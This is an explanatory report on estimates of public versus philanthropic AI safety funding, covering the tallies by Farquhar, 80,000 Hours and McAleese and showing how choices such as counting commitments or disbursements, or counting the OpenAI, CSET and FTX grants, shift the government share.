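# Public and philanthropic shares of AI safety funding: the published estimates and how counting rules change them

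## What the estimates compare

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some people in the field do technical research, for example on alignment, the problem of designing AI systems that follow their users' intentions and behave well. Others test AI models for dangerous capabilities, study how governments might regulate them, or train newcomers. The main costs are salaries, offices, equipment, and compute (the processing power needed to run experiments on AI models).

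Governments fund AI safety work through research councils, ministries and, more recently, specialised testing bodies. Foundations and wealthy donors make grants to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. AI companies employ their own safety teams. People have been adding up this funding since at least *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which described the field's makeup by its funding but warned that other measures might matter more. Published estimates still differ on who pays most, and much of the difference comes from the rules for counting.

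The largest philanthropic funder in the early tallies is Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator, it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It has funded AI safety since 2015. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so older records list it as Open Philanthropy.

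The best-known public bodies in AI safety are the safety institutes, which governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI models and study their risks. In 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its US counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes this shift as the word "safety" leaving the field's names. A budget search for that word will now miss both institutes.

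### Company money

Most comparisons of public and philanthropic funding leave out company spending, partly because outsiders do not know the figure. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online post updated in January 2025, estimates it at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The author guessed the size of the safety teams at four companies (for example, 5 to 20 people at OpenAI and 10 to 40 at Anthropic), multiplied by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover offices, compute and other costs. The author thought the estimate was probably too low, because the doubling rule was based on nonprofits and companies such as OpenAI are likely to spend far more on compute.

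Companies have since begun to publish a little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see inside AI labs and gives a snapshot of how the company divides its own compute. The snapshot covers one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, and is the source of the figure in the title of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The 6% applies only to research and development, while the $10 billion covers everything. Even if research and development took only a tenth of that spending, 6% of that tenth would be nearly $60 million in one quarter at one company.

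The other reason for leaving companies out is that they expect their spending to pay off, and safety work often does. OpenAI invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method counts as a contribution to safety, but it also made chatbots much better products, and there is no agreed way to divide the cost between the two purposes. Governments and philanthropists do not need a commercial return. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving argued that safety needs philanthropy because the rewards of more capable AI go quickly to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. If that is right, comparing public with philanthropic money shows who is funding the safety work that the market leaves unfunded.

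Leaving out company spending hides what may be the largest of the three funding sources. It also makes company money look more separate from the other two than it is, because companies often fund outside researchers through grants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund in 2023, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. A table of 2024 funding that accompanies *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* includes $3 million from this fund and $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant scheme in its total of $111.2 million, but has no line for the companies' own safety teams. Companies also contribute in kind to public projects. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic offered credits and model access to a British biosecurity laboratory (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI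 and Anthropic*).

Shares in AI companies also complicate the comparison, because their owners can give them away. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will provide $250 million in 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Such money is philanthropic funding once a foundation grants it without seeking a commercial return, but it would have been company spending if the company had used it to pay its own staff.

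### The public share

With companies set aside, a single number can express the comparison. Let G be public funding and P philanthropic funding, for the same work and the same period. The public share is

G / (G + P)

The government share is 0 if governments pay nothing and 1 if philanthropists pay nothing. A share above one half means governments pay more than philanthropists. The share doesn't measure total funding, since doubling both government and philanthropic funding leaves it unchanged.

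A counting rule that raised G and P in the same proportion would not distort the comparison, however crude the rule was. In practice, most rules affect one side more than the other, so both terms and the share depend on four decisions: which work counts as safety, whose money it is, whether to count promises or payments, and which year and countries to cover.

### Which work, and whose money

The narrow definition of AI safety counts only work that aims to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as alignment research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses such a definition and deliberately leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labour market. The broad definition also counts work on the robustness, fairness, explainability, privacy and assurance of AI in general, often called trustworthy AI. (Assurance means checking that a system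 does what its makers claim.) Someone worried about human extinction and someone worried about biased hiring software have good reasons to want different totals, so neither definition is the correct one.

The overview also estimates how much academic funding adds to AI safety beyond what the main philanthropic funds already pay for, and the result depends heavily on which academics are counted. The low estimate, $220,000 a year, covers only academics with ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and that supplied many of the field's early donors. The high estimate also includes other academics and is $64 million, nearly 300 times as much. The overview gives about $1 million as a cautious guess. Since governments fund a large part of university research, most of this uncertainty is probably about the size of G.

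Even with a firm definition, someone has to decide which grants fit it. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each of 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for funding to one or two causes, based on their websites. This method is sensible, but it depends on one person's reading of how organisations present themselves. The funders' own labels are not much more reliable. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1 million for a programme that trains engineers to work on AI alignment. Its database entry, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, lists the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". A count of grants with an AI label would miss it, although it clearly fits the narrow definition.

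The source of the money determines whether it counts as public or philanthropic, whoever does the work. Public funding comes from a government or intergovernmental budget. Philanthropic funding is money that foundations, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants) or individuals give without a commercial return. A public university that studies alignment on a foundation's grant therefore adds to P, and a private nonprofit with a government contract adds to G. If an agency and a foundation fund a programme together, whoever makes the estimate has to split the sum between P and G.

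A harder problem is double counting, because philanthropic money can pass through more than one funder before it reaches researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, got about half of its money from Open Philanthropy. Adding the two funders' totals counts some dollars twice, so the overview subtracted the transfers. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* did not, and warns that some money may appear in more than one row, though probably not enough to change the overall picture. Coefficient Giving now makes double counting harder to avoid because it also directs other donors' money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from inside the organisation, projects around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus money from dozens of other funders. Those other funders may well report the same grants as their own.

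### Promises, payments and dates

A commitment is money that a funder has announced or awarded, often for several years at once. A disbursement is money that a funder pays out in a given year. As an invented example, suppose that each year governments pay $20 million and foundations make $10 million of one-year grants. In the first year, a foundation also awards $50 million to a new institute, to be spent evenly over five years.

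If funding is counted when it is committed, philanthropic funding is $60 million in the first year, and the public share is $20 million of $80 million, or 25%. In the second year, philanthropic funding falls to $10 million, and the public share rises to $20 million of $30 million, or 67%. If funding is counted when it is disbursed, philanthropic funding is $20 million in both years, and the public share stays at 50%. The institute would receive the same amount each year, but a reader of the commitment figures would conclude that governments had overtaken philanthropy.

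The overview attributes the jumps in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals to large multi-year grants, such as $11 million over five years to CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, all of it booked in 2021. Awards have since become much larger. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), recent recommendations include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The organisation committed $352 million to AI safety work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, but its grantees clearly did not spend that much that month.

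Government funding announcements can also be hard to convert into annual figures. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind modern chatbots. A commenter on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated $20 million for 2024 alone, noting that the number of years was unclear.

Commitments mainly pose a timing problem, since funders usually pay what they promise. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of the grants it has conditionally approved eventually received funding. The one major exception was the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by a cryptocurrency exchange. It collapsed with the exchange in November 2022, and many recipients had to return what they had received in the previous three months.

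The choice of year causes smaller distortions. The UK government's financial year starts in April and the US federal year in October, while grant tallies usually follow the calendar year. The choice of countries can matter much more. For brevity, the overview covers government research funding only in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the 2024 table has just one government entry, $10 million from a US National Science Foundation programme. Leaving out a country lowers G by whatever its government spends, but may lower P very little, because the largest foundations in the tallies make grants across borders.

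### Two kinds of records

Someone who has settled all four questions still has to find the figures, which the public and philanthropic sectors record quite differently. Large foundations in this field publish lists of individual grants, with a recipient, an amount and a date. These lists are unusually convenient, so most tallies start from philanthropy.

The lists have gaps, however. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* that it published almost all of its grants but withheld some to protect a grantee's safety or privacy, or because publicity would help a grantee's political opponents. It also left out most contracts, and a backlog sometimes delayed the grants it did publish. Coefficient Giving's current rules, in *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, are similar. Its databases contain the "vast majority" of grants, typically within a few months, and some entries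 combine several grants. Until mid-2025 most grants also had a page with a short summary of the work. Without those summaries, outsiders have less information for judging whether a newer grant is for safety.

Payment adds to the delay because Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks grantees to wait until the money has arrived before discussing a grant publicly. The organisation's own commitment totals can therefore be much higher than any total an outsider could compile. Tax returns, which US foundations must file every year, fill some of the gaps, but the *Grants data fact sheet* from Candid, a nonprofit that collects such data, gives a wait of six months to two years after filing.

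In January 2025, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* used grant data to put Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding for 2024 at $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) later reported commitments of $168 million for the same year, across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Late entries and wider categories probably each explain part of the difference, but nobody has published a reconciliation. Using the $168 million figure in the 2024 table would cut the public share by about half.

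Government records are more complete but less useful for this purpose. Budgets list money by department or programme, and very few programmes have "AI safety" in the title. Even specialised statistics use similar categories. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) breaks down public investment in AI by agency for the United States and by sector for Europe. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI. Its priority areas included health, defence, the creative industries, and responsible and trustworthy AI. Perhaps almost none of the £117 million counts as safety funding under the narrow definition. The broad definition would include a fraction that the announcement did not specify, and someone counting carelessly could include the full amount.

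The errors on the two sides therefore do not cancel. Missing grants make P too low, especially in the most recent years. Missing labels make G too low if the counter includes only programmes with "safety" in the name, and too high if the counter includes whole programmes that are only partly about safety.

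## Tallies from 2014 to 2020, when governments barely appeared

In February 2017 Sebastian Farquhar published *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* on the blog of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. He estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Almost all of the 2014 money went through the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an AI safety programme.

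Farquhar added up what organisations spent, regardless of who funded them. He included organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the risk that AI far more capable than people causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Some described themselves as working on AI safety, and people in the field pointed him to others. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated the safety portion from its mix of projects. He left out near-term AI policy, as well as research on verification, auditing and transparency done for reasons other than reducing existential risk. Much of that research happens in mainstream computer science, where he found it harder to judge relevance and get budgets.

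Farquhar also tried to count money in the year the work was done. For example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, awarded a round of research grants in 2015. He assumed that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because grants take months to get through university bureaucracy. This is close to counting disbursements. For companies, he estimated how much time researchers spent on safety and counted $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including compute. At the end of 2016, he put Google DeepMind at three to four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain at 0.5 to 1.5 each.

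Farquhar broke down his totals by field of work, not by funding source, so his tally has no public share, but the items he lists allow a partial reconstruction for 2016. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million to pass on to researchers, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If FLI passed on all of it and the recipients kept to Farquhar's schedule, Musk paid for $3.7 million of work in 2016. MIRI, which relied largely on donations, had a budget of $1.75 million. Together these make up as much as $5.45 million of the $6.56 million total. The remaining $1.1 million looks too small to cover the company teams, FHI and everyone else, so Musk's part was probably lower than $3.7 million. Donors still seem to have paid for most of the work he lists.

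The public share may have been above zero, because Farquhar did not record who funded FHI or the university centres. Universities often hold government research grants, and a count of budgets would include those grants without identifying them as public money.

### The 80,000 Hours estimates

*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), published by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, starts from the donors instead. It estimates that the movement gave $40 million to reduce risks from AI in 2019, about 10% of the $416 million it gave to all causes. Most of the data came from Open Philanthropy's grants database. Because Open Philanthropy often made grants for three years or more, the author averaged its awards over 2017 to 2019 and made minor adjustments. To account for other donors, the author added up the medium-sized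 ones they knew about, rounded up to a guess of $30 million a year for long-term causes and building the movement, and assigned part of this to AI.

The public share in this estimate is zero because the post counts only people and foundations that explicitly give as part of effective altruism. This rule excludes all governments, any foundation that funded work on biased algorithms for other reasons, and even the Gates Foundation. The $40 million is a reasonable estimate of the movement's giving but a poor one of worldwide spending.

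A year later, 80,000 Hours published *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), which estimated that around $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. That does sound like a world total, though it isn't divided between governments and donors. The estimate seems to have been loose. A footnote puts spending on making AI more capable at $1 billion or more, and describes even $1 billion as around 100 times the amount spent on reducing risks, which implies about $10 million for risk reduction instead of $50 million.

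The online post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes 80,000 Hours as writing in 2019 that less than $50 million a year went to AI safety "or work specifically targeting global catastrophic biorisks". If that figure covered both fields together, it also conflicts with the later estimates for 2019, which are $40 million for AI and $41 million for biosecurity.

### The OpenAI grant

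Farquhar's forecast for 2017 was out of date within weeks. In March, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and the grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another board member.

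The argument for counting the grant as safety funding is based on its purpose. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding safety research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work it funded. It reasoned that safety researchers would need a place in the leading AI labs, and that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

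The case against counting the grant as safety funding is that most of OpenAI's work at the time was advancing the state of the art in AI, as Open Philanthropy's own announcement acknowledged. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the two organisations were mainly trading approval, with Open Philanthropy getting a board seat and OpenAI getting an endorsement as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a three-year grant of $3.75 million to MIRI that October, one eighth the size of the OpenAI grant.

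There is little evidence of what Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board achieved. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what any one board member changed.

Only a small part of the $30 million seems to qualify under the narrow definition, which counts work by its aim. At the end of 2016 OpenAI had at most 1.5 full-time safety researchers, who would cost roughly $450,000 a year at the rate Farquhar uses. The grant may have helped that team grow, but the team would have had to grow more than twentyfold to spend $10 million a year. Anyone who builds a tally from Open Philanthropy's database will still include the full $30 million, because Open Philanthropy classed the grant as work on risks from advanced AI.

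### The CSET grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises policymakers. The money was philanthropic, although CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and several of the founding staff had also worked in government.

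Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, argues that national security officials focused too much on staying technologically ahead, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could worsen an arms race. Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing pressure to act on AI and wanted them to have good advice when they acted. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Nunn-Lugar programme as a precedent for this kind of work. Through that programme, the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction.

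CSET's work was much broader than that argument, however. It planned to track technology in countries of interest to US policymakers, train people for policy jobs, and possibly cover technologies other than AI. A report on another country's AI industry might help a government either avoid an arms race or win one. Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET could attract regulation too early and do harm. Much of CSET's work on AI would probably fall outside safety even under the broad definition, because it concerns national competition rather than the reliability of AI systems. Some of it clearly counts under the narrow definition, but the grant page does not break down the budget enough to show how much.

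This grant mainly paid for advice on AI policy, so the case for counting it seems stronger than for the OpenAI grant. Farquhar might still have counted only a fraction of it, because he excluded near-term policy and scaled down the figures for organisations that worked only partly on AI safety.

### The totals with and without the two grants

Farquhar made his forecast before Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, so the grant can be added to it. Both grants can be subtracted from the 80,000 Hours estimate, which is an average over three years that include both awards. The OpenAI grant accounts for $10 million a year of that average and the CSET grant for $18.3 million. The results for 2019 are approximate because 80,000 Hours made minor adjustments.

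| Estimate | Treatment of the grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar, 2017 forecast | OpenAI grant left out, as published | $10.5 million |
| | One year of the OpenAI grant added | $20.5 million |
| | The whole OpenAI grant added | $40.5 million |
| 80,000 Hours, 2019 | Both grants averaged in, as published | $40 million |
| | Without the OpenAI grant | $30 million |
| | Without the CSET grant | about $22 million |
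| | Without either grant | about $12 million |

The two grants account for about 70% of the $40 million. Without them, the estimate for 2019 is close to Farquhar's forecast for 2017. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Farquhar included companies and counted spending, whereas 80,000 Hours excluded companies and counted awards. Even so, most of the apparent growth between them comes from the two grants, which were both made by one funder.

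Spreading each grant over its term gives a different total. If Open Philanthropy paid in equal yearly amounts, OpenAI received $10 million in 2019 and CSET received $11 million, and the total for that year would be about $33 million. Counting only the awards made in 2019 would give $55 million for CSET alone.

Large grants distort Open Philanthropy's yearly figures. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, fitted a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rose by about $9 million a year but explained 42% of the variation between years, and with seven data points the trend was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a reply to a reader, the author found that grant sizes were consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. The classification of one very large grant can therefore affect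 a total more than the classification of dozens of smaller ones.

Depending on these choices, public funding in 2019 would have had to reach either $40 million or $12 million to match philanthropy.

### Whether governments really spent nothing

None of these tallies lists a government as a funder, but the compilers were not in a good position to find government funding. Farquhar relied on organisations that called themselves AI safety groups and on suggestions from people in the field. 80,000 Hours counted donors from one movement. Hilton estimated that around 300 people worked directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to 1,500. He used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and judged what proportion of each organisation's staff to include. An official who funded research on proving that software behaves correctly would probably not have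 called it AI safety, and the people Farquhar consulted might never have heard of it.

When a reader asked why the number of people was so small, Hilton replied that hardly anyone outside effective altruism had worked on AI safety, so people from the movement had probably started most of the organisations, which others then saw as effective altruist. He added that his focus on existential risk made this overlap more likely. His explanation accurately describes part of the field's history, but it also means that the definition and the community developed together, so counting the community's organisations and finding mostly the community's money is close to circular.

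Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from a different and simple definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They argue that the ways people in the field talk about AI safety conflict with this definition. By this definition, government research on robust and explainable AI in the same years would count, even if the researchers never mentioned superintelligence.

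*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* tries to estimate how much the usual lists miss. It models the work of academics in neighbouring areas with Fermi estimates, which multiply together a chain of rough guesses. It concludes that academics contributed at least as much as effective altruism, to the nearest order of magnitude. The author was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular numbers.

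One commenter on that post would much rather have had the past decade's safety work from effective altruists than the work from everyone else. That may be a sound judgement about value, but it does not establish who paid more. Calculating a public share means counting every dollar spent on research that fits the definition equally, regardless of the research's quality.

Relevance is a more serious difficulty than quality. Let R be government spending on neighbouring research, and let d be the fraction of it that someone accepts as AI safety. Public funding is then d × R, and it equals philanthropic funding P when

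d = P / R

Suppose, as an invented example, that R was $400 million in 2019. Governments would have matched philanthropists if 10% of the research counted and P was $40 million, or if 3% counted and P was $12 million. A reader who counts only work on superintelligence might set d at almost zero, while one who counts all research on reliable AI might set it near one.

The compilers would probably have heard of any large government programme that met the narrow definition, because few people were working explicitly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI and many of them knew one another. For example, two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI. Governments therefore probably spent little on such work before 2020, though they may have spent something.

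A small grant would have been much easier to miss, and in the earliest years it could have changed the public share noticeably. If a research council had paid $500,000 in 2014 for a project that Farquhar never heard about, the public share that year would have been 22%, even if donors had provided all of the $1.75 million he did count. The same grant added to the $40 million for 2019 would have been about 1% of the total.

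## The 2023 overview that put Open Philanthropy first

In 2023 Stephen McAleese wrote *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* to help people find money for AI safety work. Most of the post describes funders and the chances of getting a grant, but it also adds up what the main funders gave each year. Open Philanthropy came first, with about $73 million in 2022. McAleese called it the largest AI safety funder in effective altruism "and probably in the world too". He revised the post in January 2024, once he had grant data for all of 2023, and again in January 2025.

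People looking for a grant need to know which funders accept applications. In 2023 those were mostly foundations, so a guide for applicants would list mostly foundations, even if a government was spending more on its own staff.

### The figures

McAleese took most of his figures from the grant lists of four philanthropic funds: Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund also supports work on pandemics and other risks, so he estimated that about half of its money went to AI in 2022 and two thirds in 2023. For all other funding, he relied on announcements and rough guesses.

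In the table below, the 2022 figures for the four funds come from the first version of the post and the 2023 figures from the January 2024 revision. McAleese gave a typical yearly amount for individual donors, universities and company safety teams, so that amount appears in both columns. Giving What We Can is a community whose members donate at least 10% of their income.

| Source | 2022 | 2023 |
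|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $46 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | $30 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million | $4.3 million |
| **Sum of the four funds** | **$117 million** | **$80.3 million** |
| Individual donors and Giving What We Can | about $2 million | about $2 million |
| Universities and the US National Science Foundation | about $1 million | about $11 million |
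| Company safety teams | $32 million | $32 million |
| Company grant schemes | – | $20 million |

Open Philanthropy gave about ten times as much as SFF in 2022 but only one and a half times as much in 2023. McAleese still thought it was probably the largest funder in the world. The combined total for companies in 2023 was slightly higher, at $52 million, but $20 million of that was for two grant schemes they announced in the last ten weeks of the year. McAleese's table for 2024 instead counts $12.9 million from the same two schemes as 2024 funding.

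The yearly totals vary much more than these two columns show. A reader who recalculated the trend line in McAleese's chart listed the totals behind it: $43.2 million in 2017, $4.3 million in 2018, $63.8 million in 2019, $19.6 million in 2020, $90.8 million in 2021 and $118.7 million in 2022. The peaks in 2017 and 2019 coincide with the OpenAI and CSET grants. The average for 2017 to 2019 is $37 million, close to 80,000 Hours' $40 million average for Open Philanthropy's awards over the same three years. McAleese gave the average increase as about $13 million a year, but no single year's change was close to that. McAleese adjusted the trend line after the reader objected that it gave too little weight to the most recent year.

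### Two large sums outside the totals

In the first version of the post, government funding appears only under academic research. McAleese noted that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had about $1 billion a year for computer science and UK Research and Innovation had a total budget of around £8 billion. He counted very little of this as AI safety funding, because he was fairly sure that most of the university groups he had listed got their money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. His estimate for universities was about $1 million a year, plus $10 million in 2023 from an NSF programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund.

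By then the UK government had announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce. The January 2024 revision has a paragraph on the taskforce, but McAleese's summary of other funding sources gives no amount for it. At $1.25 to the pound, the rate that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* uses, £100 million is $125 million, more than the four funds together gave in 2023. Whether public or philanthropic funding was larger that year therefore depends mainly on whether the announced £100 million is counted, and McAleese's totals leave it out.

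McAleese left the taskforce out partly because the number of years was unclear. He also expected it to work on communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, whereas his definition covers research. A commenter objected to the post's opening sentence, which describes AI safety as a field concerned with preventing negative outcomes from AI systems. The commenter also wanted to limit the term to research and the activities that support it, and put the taskforce and policy work under a broader term, "AI risk mitigation".

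But McAleese did not apply the restriction to research consistently. One of his examples of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants is $6.9 million to Epoch AI, which he described elsewhere in the post as working on non-technical areas such as governance. If general support for Epoch AI counts, a government team working on the same risks probably should too. The unknown number of years is a better reason for leaving out the taskforce, though a rough figure would have been more informative than none. A reader's forecast for 2024 included the taskforce at $20 million a year, which makes the public share 16%. In McAleese's own table for 2024, which leaves it out, the public share is 10%.

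McAleese left out an even larger philanthropic sum, a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received in 2021. It was about seven times the total in his chart for that year. The chart does include two smaller cryptocurrency gifts, $15 million to MIRI and $25 million to FLI, so he did not treat all such gifts alike.

Leaving out the $665 million still makes sense in a tally of money that reached safety work, because FLI kept most of it. The reader who made the 2024 forecast guessed that FLI could turn the cryptocurrency into $300 million and spend $30 million a year, but doubted it would spend nearly that much. McAleese later estimated FLI's 2024 AI safety grants at $5 million. Counting both missing sums in full in the years they were announced would greatly widen philanthropy's lead in 2021 and put governments ahead in 2023.

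### One list of grants, several totals

By early 2024 Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, in grants averaging $1.67 million. That implies about 200 grants, few enough for one person to sort. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a short online post from 2024, sorted them in a few hours.

The author downloaded Open Philanthropy's grant list, kept the grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and separated policy grants from the rest. The author then assigned the remaining grants to areas such as evaluations, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and field-building (training and recruiting people), usually judging a grant by its name alone, and acknowledged that there were definitely errors.

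Without policy and evaluations, the author counted $62.1 million for 2022 and $43.4 million for 2023. McAleese's totals for Open Philanthropy in those years were $73 million and $46 million. The narrower count is lower in both years, as expected, but the difference of only $2.6 million in 2023 would have to cover all policy and evaluation grants that year.

This seems far too little for governance. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives $18.4 million for governance in 2023 and $24.6 million for technical safety, although these figures may include other funders. McAleese may have left out many governance grants because his definition covers research, or the 2024 post may have counted some of them as technical. The close agreement is therefore weak evidence that either total is right.

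McAleese lists five of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants as examples, and they show how much the sorting matters:

| Grant | Amount | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, interpretability research | $2.6 million | Technical research |
| FAR AI, general support | $460,000 | Mostly technical research |
| Center for AI Safety, general support | $4.0 million | Research, field-building and policy |
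| Epoch AI, general support | $6.9 million | Study of trends in AI |
| Conjecture, for the SERI MATS programme | $245,000 | Field-building |

The five grants total $14.2 million. Only the EleutherAI grant has "research" in its title, so a strict count of technical research gives $2.6 million. Including FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety raises this to $7.1 million. General support grants make up $11.4 million of the total, and their titles don't show what the money paid for. Someone sorting grants by title has to guess from the recipient's reputation, and can end up putting all of an organisation's funding in one category even when the organisation does several kinds of work.

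Open Philanthropy's categories also changed. In 2023 it granted $223,569 for ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for alignment work, and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI (Longterm Wiki, *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program*). It filed ARENA's next grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" (Longterm Wiki, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2024)*). Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists $2.4 million for MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, under the same heading.

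The filter in the 2024 post missed both of the later grants. The author projected that funding for technical safety other than evaluations would fall by 83% between 2022 and 2024. The change in filing probably accounts for a little of that fall, but some of it was real. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited these grants and that the organisation had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

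The sorting also affects public money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts the UK taskforce as field-building, which is partly why field-building is its largest category, at $326.1 million. Counting only technical research would exclude many philanthropic training grants, but also the largest government commitment of 2023.

### The FTX Future Fund in the 2022 total

More than a quarter of the money McAleese counted for 2022 came from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched that February. The fund pledged to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. By September it had promised more than $160 million to over 110 nonprofits, according to Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations*.

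Most of that money was for other causes, including vaccine research, education and solar panels. McAleese estimated that $32 million went to AI safety between February and August. The largest grant he mentions is $5 million to Ought for Elicit, an AI research assistant. He also mentions a $1.5 million grant for research on alignment theory at Cornell University.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. They warned that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some university researchers never received the money they had expected, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to.

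McAleese tried to allow for this by leaving out grants made after 1 August. Under US bankruptcy law, FTX's new managers could most easily reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the filing, a period that began around 11 August. His cutoff excludes the grants most at risk, but not earlier grants that the fund had promised and never paid. McAleese acknowledged that $32 million could be too high for that reason. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a lower figure of $18.7 million, which covers only grants to named recipients.

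The same post compares the $18.7 million with a pledge of about $160 million and treats the difference as money the fund announced but never delivered. This greatly exaggerates the shortfall, because the $160 million appears to be the September total for all causes, while the $18.7 million is for AI safety alone. For the fund as a whole, The Deep Dive cites a Reuters figure of $132 million spent.

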